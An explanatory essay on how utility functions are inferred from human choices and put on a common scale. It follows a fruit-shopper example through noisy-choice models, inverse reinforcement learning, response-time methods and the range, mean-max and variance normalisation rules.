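# The scale and bounds of utility functions inferred from human preferences

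## Inferring what people want from what they choose

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, so that preferred gambles have the higher expected number. Economists and computer scientists estimate such functions from behaviour, assuming that what people choose is evidence of what they want. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two research traditions that began independently and arrived at similar mathematics. Econometricians infer preferences to predict the effects of policies without close precedent, such as a large cut in Denmark's tax on new cars. Machine learning researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning, and use it to train a system from human examples when nobody can write down its goal directly, as with scrambling an egg. The largest application that Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers'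 route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, and its recommendations raised route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

Chatbot developers similarly have people compare two answers to the same prompt, then train a reward model, a network that scores AI outputs, to predict which answer people prefer. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI safety, describes the most far-reaching version of the idea, which is to use human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about. An AI would then maximise that function, so that it does better for people than they could do for themselves.

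Most of the difficulties appear even in a small example. A system watches a shopper buy fruit at a market and must then buy fruit for her. The stalls sell apples, which are reliable, and mangoes, which may be ripe or spoiled. Nobody can tell whether a mango is ripe before cutting it open.

### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is what the shopper ends up with: an apple, a ripe mango or a spoiled one. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, so buying a mango at a stall where half the mangoes are ripe is a lottery. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a spoiled mango has utility 0 for her, an apple 3 and a ripe mango 4. A mango from the stall where half are ripe then has expected utility 2, so she does better with an apple. At a stall where four in five are ripe, a mango has expected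 utility 3.2, so she does better with the mango.

The numbers come from the shopper's attitude to gambles. The method goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with holiday destinations. For the shopper, it involves finding the chance of ripeness at which she no longer minds whether she gets the apple or the mango. If that chance is three in four, the apple's utility is three quarters of the way from the spoiled mango's to the ripe mango's. On a scale where the spoiled mango is 0 and the ripe one is 4, the apple is therefore 3.

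Knowing only the order of her preferences would not be enough. If the apple's utility is 1, the ranking is the same, but the half-ripe mango now beats the apple, 2 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has a similar case about a walker who faces a 60 percent chance of rain. If carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet 0 and walking dry without an umbrella 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 to 4.

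Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved exactly how much freedom remains. They put four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: for any worst, middle and best option, some mixture of the worst and the best is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
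- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, in the same proportion, never reverses her preference between them.

With finitely many outcomes, her preferences meet all four conditions if and only if some utility function u exists such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Any other function that describes the same preferences has the form a·u + b, where a is a positive constant and b is any constant. Here is the shopper's function beside 5u + 2.

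| Option | u | 5u + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled mango | 0 | 2 |
| Apple | 3 | 17 |
| Ripe mango | 4 | 22 |
| Mango, half of them ripe | 2 | 12 |
| Mango, four in five ripe | 3.2 | 18 |

In both columns the apple beats the half-ripe gamble and loses to the better one. Since probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of 5u + 2 is always five times the expected value of u, plus 2, and multiplying by 5 and adding 2 cannot change which of two numbers is larger. Adding 2 moves the zero point, and multiplying by 5 changes the scale, which is the size of the unit in which the function is written. Ratios between differences stay the same, so the step from spoiled mango to apple is three times the step from apple to ripe mango in both columns. Saying that a ripe mango is worth 4 to her is therefore meaningless until someone fixes a zero and a unit.

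People break these conditions. In a problem from the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of $2,500, a 66 percent chance of $2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Without the 66 percent chance of $2,400 that both options share, the same people prefer a 33 percent chance of $2,500 to a 34 percent chance of $2,400. This violates independence, so no utility function fits both choices. Anyone who infers utilities from actual behaviour has to allow for choices that do not fit a utility function.

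### A model of imperfect choice

The usual way to leave room is choice noise: people sometimes pick the worse option, and they do so less often when more is at stake. The standard formula for a choice between A and B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

where u is expected utility if the options are lotteries. In words: take the difference in utility between the two options, multiply it by β, and convert the result into a probability. A difference of zero gives a coin toss. With β at 1, a difference of 1 in A's favour gives A a 73 percent chance, a difference of 2 gives 88 percent, and a difference of 5 gives more than 99 percent. The parameter β measures how reliably a larger utility difference leads to the better choice. At β = 0 the shopper picks at random whatever the options are, and as β grows without limit she always picks the better one.

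The formula is much older than machine learning. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Fang, Han and colleagues write the formula without β, which is equivalent to setting β to 1. They also note that it depends only on differences in utility, so adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the predictions, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory.

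There are two explanations for the noise. In the economists' explanation, the shopper makes no mistakes, but she knows things the observer does not, such as that she has mangoes at home or guests coming. Rawat and Rust show that if these hidden influences follow a particular bell-like distribution, her choices follow the formula exactly. In the other explanation, she does make mistakes, and *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models β as depending on factors such as fatigue and how well people understand their own attitude to risk. The difference matters for a system meant to improve on her shopping, because it must determine which of her choices to treat as mistakes.

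The formula is convenient and remains the standard assumption, but its critics have a good case. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) objects that people depart from the best choice more systematically than random noise would, and builds false beliefs and biases into its model of the chooser. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and argues that no utility function captures all of human motivation, since people also act for reasons. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) propose a more modest change in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. Developers of reward models typically use one fixed β for all annotators and comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead have a language model estimate how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and lower β for those more likely to be biased, so that they count for less.

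### From choices to an action

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, combined these pieces into a procedure. Because behaviour usually contains too little information to identify a single reward function, they assigned a probability to every candidate instead of picking one. In their four-state example, at least three reward functions explain the same behaviour.

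This example uses two candidate utility functions for the shopper. Both assign 0 to a spoiled mango and 4 to a ripe one. The apple-lover function assigns 3 to an apple, and the mango-lover function assigns 1. Before seeing any evidence, the system gives each candidate a probability of one half. These probabilities are its prior.

Now she visits the half-ripe stall four times and buys three apples and one mango. For the apple-lover an apple there is better than a mango by 1. For the mango-lover it is worse by 1. With β at 1, the formula gives each apple purchase a probability of 0.73 under the first candidate and 0.27 under the second, so each apple multiplies the odds in favour of the apple-lover by about 2.7. The single mango divides them by the same amount. After four visits the odds stand at about 7.4 to 1. The updated probabilities, roughly 88 percent and 12 percent, are the posterior.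 (Had the system assumed that she never errs, the first apple would have eliminated the mango-lover and the mango would have eliminated the apple-lover, leaving no candidate at all.)

Suppose the system then has to shop at a stall where seven mangoes in ten are ripe. It could work out the expected utility of each purchase under each candidate and weight the results by the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that it can make the same choice with less work by first averaging the candidate functions, with the same weights, and then maximizing expected utility under the average. The averaged function gives an apple 0.88 × 3 + 0.12 × 1, or about 2.76. A ripe mango stays at 4, so the gamble on a mango is worth 2.8, and the system buys the mango.

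The system buys the mango even though it is 88 percent sure that she is an apple-lover, who would get a utility of 3 from the apple and 2.8 from the mango. An apple-lover would lose only 0.2 by getting the mango, while a mango-lover would lose 1.8 by getting the apple. That difference is large enough to outweigh the lower probability that she is a mango-lover.

### What the procedure leaves open

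The calculation used numbers that did not come from the shopper's choices, and it raises three questions. All three had already come up in a design for a superhuman AI that Tim Freeman discussed on the SL4 mailing list in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* (2007).

A person's purchases do not fix the scale of her utility function. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, halving every number in the mango-lover's function, so that an apple has utility 0.5 and a ripe mango 2, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. If that candidate is also given a β of 2, it predicts her purchases exactly as before, so the posterior stays the same. But in the new average the apple comes to 2.70 and the mango gamble to 2.63, so the system buys the apple. The change of unit would not matter with only one function, but it changes the decision here because the system averages two.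 More data of the same kind does not fix the scale either. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a system learned from 30 stated preferences a function that generated the same preferences as the hidden one but had different values.

The second question is whether evidence could ever supply a bound, a finite limit that no utility exceeds, or whether a designer must always impose one. No utility in the shopper's story exceeds 4, but only because the list of outcomes includes nothing better than a ripe mango. In Ramachandran and Amir's simplest prior, every reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax, where the designer chooses Rmax. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), a model of how people work out one another's values, likewise confines the average weights on self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt to between −1 and 1 before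 any choices are observed.

If utilities have no bound, the candidate utility functions can include one that matches the apple-lover on apples and mangoes but assigns a utility of one billion to a durian, a fruit that no stall has ever offered the shopper. This is an extreme hypothesis, meaning one that is very improbable but assigns an enormous utility. The shopper's purchases of apples and mangoes can't make it less probable relative to the apple-lover, because both candidates predict those purchases equally well. If its posterior probability is one in a million, it still adds 1,000 to the durian's averaged utility. A one percent chance of finding a durian is then worth more than the certainty of a ripe mango.

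The problem gets worse if the system's uncertainty about the durian has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of large values falls so slowly that the average may be infinite or undefined. Suppose the chance that the durian's utility exceeds x is 1/x for every x above 1, which gives a one in ten chance that it exceeds 10 and a one in a thousand chance that it exceeds 1,000. The values between 10 and 100 add about 2.3 to the average, as do the values in every tenfold range after that. Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the average is infinite. (Under a normal distribution, or bell curve, the chances shrink so fast that very large values add almost nothing.) With the heavy tail, the system prefers any chance of a durian, however slim, to every apple and mango in the market, and it cannot even prefer a good chance of a durian to a poor one, since both have infinite expected utility.

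## What choices reveal about the scale of utility

In the noisy-choice formula, β and the utility difference appear only as a product, so multiplying the difference by some factor and dividing β by the same factor leaves the predictions unchanged.

If a person chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, the formula implies that β times the utility difference is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(0.73/0.27), which is about 1. The difference could be 1 with β = 1, or 10 with β = 0.1. In the second case, she cares ten times as much about getting A and is ten times as careless. Observing a million choices would give the 73 percent figure to within a tenth of a percentage point, but both explanations would still fit.

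Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, calls this a duality between β (the inverse temperature) and the scale of rewards, since choice data "identify only the product of inverse temperature and reward scale". A claim about the right value of β is therefore meaningless until someone fixes the scale. The same trade-off applies to the penalty coefficient in language-model training. Pitis also derives the formula from axioms about rational choice, but these do not determine β either. Researchers usually respond by setting the noise to 1. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, do this explicitly and report rewards in the resulting units.

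An analyst who treats a guess about β as fact runs into trouble. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, infer payoffs from how people play competitive games. They write τ for 1/β and θ for the weights that determine the payoffs. Multiplying θ and τ by the same constant leaves the predicted play unchanged, so careful players in a game for pennies can look exactly like careless players in a game for fortunes. Earlier methods of this type assumed that the analyst knew τ. To measure the effect of assuming the wrong τ, Virk and colleagues simulated random games with ten actions per player, a true τ of 2 and 10,000 observed plays, and averaged the results over 50 trials.

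| τ used by the analyst | Error in the estimated weights |
|---|---|
| 1 (too low) | 0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| 4 (too high) | 1.04 |
| Estimated from the data | 0.12 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weight vector had length 1, so halving τ, which halves the estimated vector, puts the estimate about 0.5 away from the truth. Doubling τ doubles the estimated vector and puts it about 1 away.

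The estimator behind the result in the last row replaces an assumption about β with an assumption about the size of the rewards, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity. It isn't given τ, but it is given that the true vector has length 1, and it uses that length to separate θ from τ in the ratio θ/τ. When Virk and colleagues gave it a wrong length, between a tenth of the true one and ten times as much, its estimate of τ was wrong by the same factor. The direction of the vector, meaning the relative importance of the different features, stayed accurate throughout, so an analyst who only wants relative importance needs neither assumption.

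### What rankings, noisy comparisons and lotteries can settle

How much an observer can learn about the relative importance of outcomes depends on the data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which reward functions each source of data would leave indistinguishable, even in unlimited amounts. They then ask whether these functions would lead to different results in the intended use. If not, the ambiguity is harmless.

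The table below gives four descriptions of the fruit shopper and the behaviour each predicts. In the two middle columns, she can see which mangoes are ripe. The last column gives the chance of ripeness at which she values an uncut mango and an apple equally.

| Utility of spoiled mango, apple, ripe mango | β | Picks ripe mango over apple | Picks apple over spoiled mango | Break-even chance of ripeness |
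|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 73% | 95% | 75% |
| 0, 30, 40 | 0.1 | 73% | 95% | 75% |
| 0, 3, 4 | 2 | 88% | 99.8% | 75% |
| 0, 1, 4 | 1 | 95% | 73% | 25% |

All of these descriptions fit an error-free ranking of the three outcomes. So does one in which a ripe mango is worth four million, because any transformation of the utilities that keeps their order also keeps the ranking. The ranking is enough for a system that only gives her the best fruit it can see, but not for one that has to gamble on her behalf.

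A person who makes mistakes, then, can reveal more than a person who makes none. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove a version of this for someone who is still finding out what she likes. If an observer knows only that her average shortfall from the best action shrinks towards zero, the observer can at best learn which action is best, and no algorithm can guarantee a good estimate of how large the rewards are. If her behaviour instead settles into the noisy-choice pattern, the observer can recover the sizes by counting how often she takes each action. But this method requires β and the total of the rewards to be given, and these set the unit and the zero of the scale.

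Noisy comparisons separate every pair of rows in the table except the first and second. In the first row, 73 percent and 95 percent correspond to values of 1 and 3 for the product of β and the utility difference, so the step from spoiled mango to apple is three times the step from apple to ripe mango. This ratio is the same for any β, because β cancels.

The relative strength of preferences inferred from choices depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Pitis shows that with three or more options, only the exponential formula gives better options higher probabilities and makes the relative probability of two options depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of the other options. With only two options, any increasing function of the difference meets both requirements, and reward models usually learn from pairs. Suppose people express one preference in 73 percent of choices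 and another in 99.9 percent. The standard formula makes the second preference 6.9 times as strong as the first. If the noise follows a normal distribution instead, the ratio is 5.0.

Larger menus bring a different problem. Pitis imagines eleven equally good answers to a prompt, ten of which paraphrase one another. The formula predicts that a person will choose one of the ten paraphrases 91 percent of the time. But a person who sees only two ideas might pick the eleventh answer half the time. With β at 1, an observer who applies the formula would conclude that she values that answer 2.3 units more than any paraphrase, even though she values them all equally.

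A more basic doubt is whether the frequency of a choice tracks its importance at all. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two corrections to a chatbot's answer, one removing an obvious spelling mistake and the other removing dangerous medical advice. Nearly everybody prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so the formula assigns both corrections about the same value. The example is convincing because people rarely misjudge spelling, but only since the comparison is easy, which has little to do with how much is at stake. Most real datasets don't even provide the frequency, since each pair of answers is compared only once and the model has to generalise from other pairs.

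Lotteries avoid these problems because the probabilities in the gamble do the measuring. Suppose a person is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with a 25 percent chance and C otherwise. Then

u(B) = 0.25·u(A) + 0.75·u(C)

and subtracting u(C) from both sides gives

u(B) − u(C) = 0.25·(u(A) − u(C)).

B's utility lies a quarter of the way from C's to A's. In the last row of the table, for example, A is the ripe mango, B is the apple and C is the spoiled mango. If C's utility is 0 and A's is 4, then B's is 1.

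This calculation doesn't use β. If the person chooses noisily, an observer can find her point of indifference by looking for the gamble at which she splits her choices evenly. An even split means equal utility under both the logistic formula and the bell curve, so their different results for the 99.9 percent case no longer matter. The method does require that she satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, which the people in Allais's problem do not, and that the observer know what odds she believes she is facing. If she thinks a stall's mangoes are riper than they are, the observer will put the apple in the wrong place on the utility scale.

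Choices between lotteries cannot distinguish the first three rows of the table either, because those rows describe the same preferences, though they differ in unit and carefulness.

### A further ambiguity when choices have later effects

Often an action pays off partly through what it makes possible afterwards. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assigns a reward to each action in each situation, or state, and supposes that people maximise the sum of their rewards over time, with each step into the future shrinking a reward by a factor γ. An observer can then rewrite the rewards without changing the behaviour. The recipe is to attach an arbitrary number Φ to every state and replace each reward r(s, a) with

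r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ·E[Φ(next state)].

This is potential shaping. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 10 at the market and 0 at home. The shopper now earns an extra 10 for leaving the market and an extra 10 − 9 = 1 for staying one more step. If she stays for one step and then leaves, she earns 1 now and 10 a step later, which is worth 9 today, so she still gains 10 in total. Every plan that starts at the market gains 10, so her ranking of plans stays the same even though leaving earns a larger immediate reward.

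Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that shaping does not change the choice probabilities, and gives the converse, which goes back to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, that two reward functions produce the same noisy behaviour only if they differ by shaping. Van der Laan and colleagues point out that the wide range of reward functions consistent with the same behaviour includes the logarithm of the choice probabilities, under which the future adds nothing to any decision. That function still compares plans correctly in the setting where the observer collected the data. If the setting changes so that the same action leads somewhere new, the extra terms from shaping no longer cancel, and two reward functions that fit the data equally well can lead to different plans.

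Economists usually remove this ambiguity by assuming a value for the reward of one action in every state. Van der Laan and colleagues suggest that it can be reasonable to assign a reward of zero to an outside option, such as buying nothing. This assumption fixes the zero point in each state but not the unit. Kang sets the unit by fixing the scale of the noise at 1 throughout.

### Measuring the strength of a preference

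If choices provide too little information about how strong a preference is, researchers can also record other data. Decision time is the easiest to collect, and it is useful because people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a psychological model in which evidence builds up as a random walk. The walk drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility difference d, with random noise on top, and the person decides when it reaches a barrier at distance a on either side. A cautious person has a distant barrier. The model gives

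P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average decision time = (a/d)·tanh(ad)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The first line is the noisy-choice formula with 2a in place of β, so choices alone yield only the product of a and d. Now code each choice as +1 or −1 and divide the average choice by the average decision time. The result is d/a. An observer who has both the product and the quotient can solve for a and d separately.

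Two people can both choose A 73 percent of the time even though one takes four times as long to decide. Suppose the faster person has a utility difference of 0.5 and a barrier at 1, and takes 0.92 units of time on average. The slower person cares half as much and is twice as cautious, with a difference of 0.25 and a barrier at 2, and takes 3.7 units.

Fitting a drift-diffusion model to choices and decision times separates strength of preference (the drift) from caution (the barrier), which can't be done from choices alone. It doesn't produce an absolute unit, because the model sets the noise in the random walk to 1. Doubling the drift, the barrier and the noise together would leave every choice and decision time unchanged. In effect, the method measures a preference relative to the person's own mental noise, so comparing two people this way assumes that they are equally noisy.

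Decision times are most useful in practice when choices are nearly unanimous. Two people who pick A 99.9 and 99.99 percent of the time will both usually choose it in all of 100 trials, although the formula implies products of 6.9 and 9.2. If they are equally cautious, the second person decides about a quarter faster. In simulations built on three real-world datasets, *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* found that adding decision times substantially reduced errors in identifying a person's best option, though the times added little for weak preferences.

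Actual response times also depend on how fast a person reads and how long the text is. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of the times, and only within groups such as one annotator's comparisons. If an annotator settles one comparison in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3, the method trains the utility function to assign a larger difference between the two options in the faster comparison. In 100 runs on artificial data with simulated response times, the method matched a model trained on choices alone while using 61 to 83 percent as much data. Shuffling the times removed the advantage, so the gain came from the timing. For language models, Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement among annotators as the signal of preference strength, so their results provide little evidence of how well the method handles real human response times.

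Ranking the comparisons adds information that ranking the outcomes does not. If the shopper decides faster between an apple and a spoiled mango than between a ripe mango and an apple, the apple's utility is more than halfway up from the spoiled mango's to the ripe mango's, which rules out the last row of the table above. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, enough such rankings determine the utility function except for its zero and its unit. Accordingly, they measure success by correlating the true utility differences with the predicted ones, which gives the same score if every utility u becomes 2u + 5.

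The other method is to ask people directly. Whitfill and Slocum had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. No money changed hands. The labellers reported that naming a sum took about 6 to 10 percent longer than simply choosing. The stated value was 6.34 for a pair in which the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message, and 0.13 for a pair in which both answers explained the nuclear family correctly. A model trained on the stated sums predicted the sums for new pairs with a squared error 55.92 percent lower than that of a model trained only on choices.

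That comparison somewhat favours the first model, since squared error depends on the unit and only that model had learned from sums of money. The result is still good evidence that people can report how strong their preferences are, and that choices alone leave out much of this information. Stated sums recover the missing ratio between the spelling correction and the medical one, provided that an extra dollar means the same to a labeller in both cases. The sums are also in a common unit, the dollar, but Whitfill and Slocum remove it by dividing each labeller's answers by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary.

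### When the scale stops being a convention

The missing unit doesn't matter for a single fixed utility function, because the function's scale is a convention and no choice of scale can be wrong. Multiplying the shopper's utilities by 10 changes none of the decisions a system would make for her, so the ambiguity is harmless in the sense that Skalse and colleagues define.

Rescaling a utility function stops being harmless when the system averages it with another. At the stall where seven mangoes in ten are ripe, halving the mango-lover's utilities was enough to switch the system's purchase from the mango to the apple. Multiplying the mango-lover's utilities by a constant k and dividing that candidate's β by k keeps the odds at 7.4 to 1 for the apple-lover. The system then buys the mango only if the mango-lover's loss from getting the apple, 1.8k, is greater than 7.4 times the apple-lover's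 loss from getting the mango, 0.2. This requires k to be above about 0.82.

The shopper's purchases don't measure k, so they can't show whether it is above or below 0.82. If the shopper bought one more apple from the half-ripe stall, the odds would rise to about 20 to 1 and the threshold to 2.2. The system would then switch to the apple if k were 1 but not if k were 3. As evidence for one candidate accumulates, the scale of the other matters less.

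Adding utilities across situations creates the same difficulty. Whitfill and Slocum describe a choice between two chatbots. One corrects a critical medical error, an improvement worth 100, and the other improves the spelling and style of two other answers, worth 0.2 each. The second chatbot gives the preferred answer in two of the three cases, but the first provides the larger total improvement, 100 compared with 0.4. They prove that no algorithm restricted to such error-free binary comparisons can always find the best model, because ranking the answers to each prompt does not determine how much is at stake in that prompt.

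Much of the literature sets β = 1 for everybody, which fixes the scale of every person's utilities. Suppose two people must share a purchase. One chooses A over B 73 percent of the time, and the other chooses B over A 88 percent of the time. With β = 1 for both, the utility differences are 1 and 2, so the sum favours B. But if the first person was tired and had a β of 0.25, their true difference is 4, and the sum favours A. Setting β to 1 gives more weight to whoever chooses more consistently, whether or not that person has more at stake. Dividing by each labeller's standard deviation has a similar effect, since it gives a labeller who cares little about any of the answers as much influence as one who cares a great deal. Any rule for a common scale has to settle how much each person's stakes, or each hypothesis's, should count, and this can't be determined from the choices alone.

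## Putting different utility functions on one scale

Suppose a system is choosing between options X and Y for someone, and two utility functions might describe her preferences. The first has a probability of 0.9 and assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y. The second has a probability of 0.1 and assigns 0 to X and 20 to Y. Averaging the two functions, weighted by probability, gives 0.9 for X and 2 for Y, so the system picks Y, even though Y is probably the worse option for her. If the second function assigned 1 to Y instead of 20, X would win by 0.9 to 0.1. Both versions of the second function describe the same preferences, so her choices don't determine which one to use.

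The same arithmetic applies when a system adds up several people's utilities. If nine housemates would each gain 1 from X and a tenth would gain 20 from Y, the total favours Y by 20 to 9. Economists call the difficulty of putting these gains on one scale the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, by MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, treats it as formally analogous to being unsure which moral theory is right, and studies rules that apply to both.

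The simplest such rule is range normalisation, which rescales every function so that its worst option has utility 0 and its best has utility 1. This turns the 20 into a 1, and X wins. With only two options, however, range normalisation is equivalent to a vote, because the preferred option in each function gets 1 and the other gets 0, however strong the preference. The same is true of every rule based only on the spread of utilities over the available options, so these rules can disagree only when there are three or more options.

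### Three rules and a case where they disagree

Each rule divides a utility function by some measure of how much is at stake under it:

- Range normalisation divides by the difference between the best option and the worst.
- Mean-max normalisation divides by the difference between the best option and the average option.
- Variance normalisation divides by the standard deviation, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. (The variance is the standard deviation squared.)

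In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019), Stuart Armstrong interprets most of these measures as how much utility you would give up elsewhere to control a decision. The range is the most you would give up if a nemesis would otherwise pick the worst option for you. The mean-max difference is the most you would give up if the option would otherwise be picked at random. Variance has no such interpretation, because it depends on squared utilities. It measures how much the options' utilities typically differ.

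The following case separates the rules. The system gives the function u1 a probability of 0.6 and u2 a probability of 0.4.

| Function | A | B | C | Best minus worst | Best minus mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.47 |
| u2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.47 |

The two utility functions have equal ranges, so range normalisation changes nothing, and A scores 0.6 against 0.4 for B and C. Their standard deviations are also equal, so A still scores higher under variance normalisation, 1.27 against 0.85. Mean-max normalisation multiplies u1 by 1.5 and u2 by 3. A then scores 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, while B and C each score 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the system picks B or C. A random choice already satisfies u2 two times out of three, so control adds little under u2, and dividing by that small gain gives u2 more weight.

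The rules also give different results for the fruit shopper. The apple-lover and mango-lover functions both run from 0 to 4, so range normalisation doesn't change them and the system buys the mango. Mean-max normalisation, applied to the three outcomes, multiplies the mango-lover's utilities by 0.71 relative to the apple-lover's. This is below the threshold of 0.82, so the system buys the apple.

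Armstrong defends mean-max in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* because, he argues, an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best. He doubts that the worst case should matter, since a rule that depends on it seems open to extortion. But u2 is just u1 turned upside down, and it is hard to see why one should count twice as much as the other. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord reject mean-max for this reason.

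### The argument for variance normalisation

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively conclude that variance normalisation is the best rule of this kind. They write mainly about moral theories. Their basic premise is "equal say", the principle that if someone finds two theories equally probable, the theories should have equal influence on her decisions.

Two views about population show why the choice of scale matters. Total utilitarianism values the sum of everyone's wellbeing, and average utilitarianism values the mean. If we choose units so that the two agree about worlds with a single person, differences in value in a world of billions are far larger under total utilitarianism, so it determines nearly every decision even if it is improbable. If we choose units so that they agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines nearly every decision instead. Either choice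 favours one of the theories before we consider the evidence.

One objection to giving theories equal say is that some theories imply higher stakes than others, and that nobody can be unfair to a theory. MacAskill and colleagues take this seriously but disagree among themselves about whether equal say has any bearing on how theories really compare. They think the principle is easier to defend as a way to keep a very improbable theory with enormous stakes from determining every decision, and as a way to make a decision possible when no true comparison exists.

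Next, they argue that range normalisation violates equal say. In their example, Sophie could save her family by lying to a murderer. She is 99 percent confident in a version of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1 percent confident in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad under the absolutist theory as the difference between the best and worst possible worlds is under utilitarianism. Saving a family of four would make up only about one five-billionth of that difference, so she must not lie. Even a one in a hundred million chance that absolutism is true would be enough to forbid the lie. The absolutist theory has this much influence because it puts almost every option at one end of its scale or the other, and variance normalisation reduces the influence of such theories.

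MacAskill and colleagues make "say" precise in two ways. In the geometric version, a flat theory, which rates all options equally, has no say, so a theory's say is its distance from the nearest flat theory. With utilities as coordinates, u1 is the point (1, 0, 0) and the nearest flat point is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The straight-line distance between them is 0.82, which is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of options, so equal distance means equal variance. If distance instead means the largest gap in any single coordinate, the same reasoning yields range normalisation. They admit that straight-line distance is not obviously the right kind, but note in its favour that it treats all directions alike.

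The other version comes from the study of voting power. Suppose a theory's probability rises by a tiny amount, and nothing is known about how the remaining probability is divided among other theories. The chance that this reverses a choice between two options is proportional to the difference in their utility under the theory. The gain from a reversal, measured by the theory, is that same difference, so the expected gain is proportional to the difference squared. The average squared difference between two randomly drawn options is twice the variance, so a little extra probability produces the same expected gain for theories with equal variances. If only the chance of a reversal counts, the argument instead supports equalising the average absolute difference between options.

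Variance normalisation is the only rule that both versions can support. But each version depends on a choice that could reasonably have been made differently, and both assume from the start that all the utility functions should have equal say. They therefore give little reason to adopt the rule to someone who thinks some functions should count for more.

### How the list of options affects the result

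All three rules measure spread over a list of options, so the result depends on what is on the list. Suppose we add a fourth option, D, to A, B and C, with utility −9 under u1 and 0 under u2. Nobody would choose D, but it widens the range of u1 to 10. After range normalisation, A is then only 0.1 better than B under u1, and the system switches from A to B. Armstrong notes that every reasonable rule has some dependence of this kind, and that every such rule lets someone gain by misreporting her utilities in some situations.

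Adding copies of an option can change the decision under mean-max and variance normalisation, but not under range normalisation. In the table above, each function gives B and C the same utility. Without C, mean-max normalisation favours A by 1.2 to 0.8, so adding the copy reversed the decision. For variance normalisation, let u1 be (1, 0, 0) with probability 0.55, and u2 be (0, 1, 0.5) with probability 0.45. A wins by 1.17 to 1.10. If two more copies of C are added, B wins by 1.42 to 1.38, although C is not the top option under either function.

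Irrelevant information can have a similar effect. Suppose one utility function depends only on what the agent does on Mondays and another only on what it does on Tuesdays, and the agent learns on Tuesdays whether a document is in blue or black ink. Its possible plans now include doing one thing if the ink is blue and another if it is black. If the two colours are equally likely, the Tuesday function's variance over all plans halves, and variance normalisation gives that function 41 percent more weight. The best, worst and average plans are as good as before, so the other two rules give the same result. Armstrong calls this failure of variance normalisation "a big worry", and finds that range normalisation, though crude, has the best formal properties of the rules he compares.

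Part of the problem comes from normalising separately for each decision. If the only options are peanut and tomato sauce, and two of three friends slightly prefer peanut but the third could die from it, all three rules choose peanut. MacAskill and colleagues call normalising for each decision narrow, and prefer a broad method that measures spread over all the decisions someone might face. Death is then near the bottom of the allergic friend's scale, while the choice of sauce makes very little difference on the others' scales.

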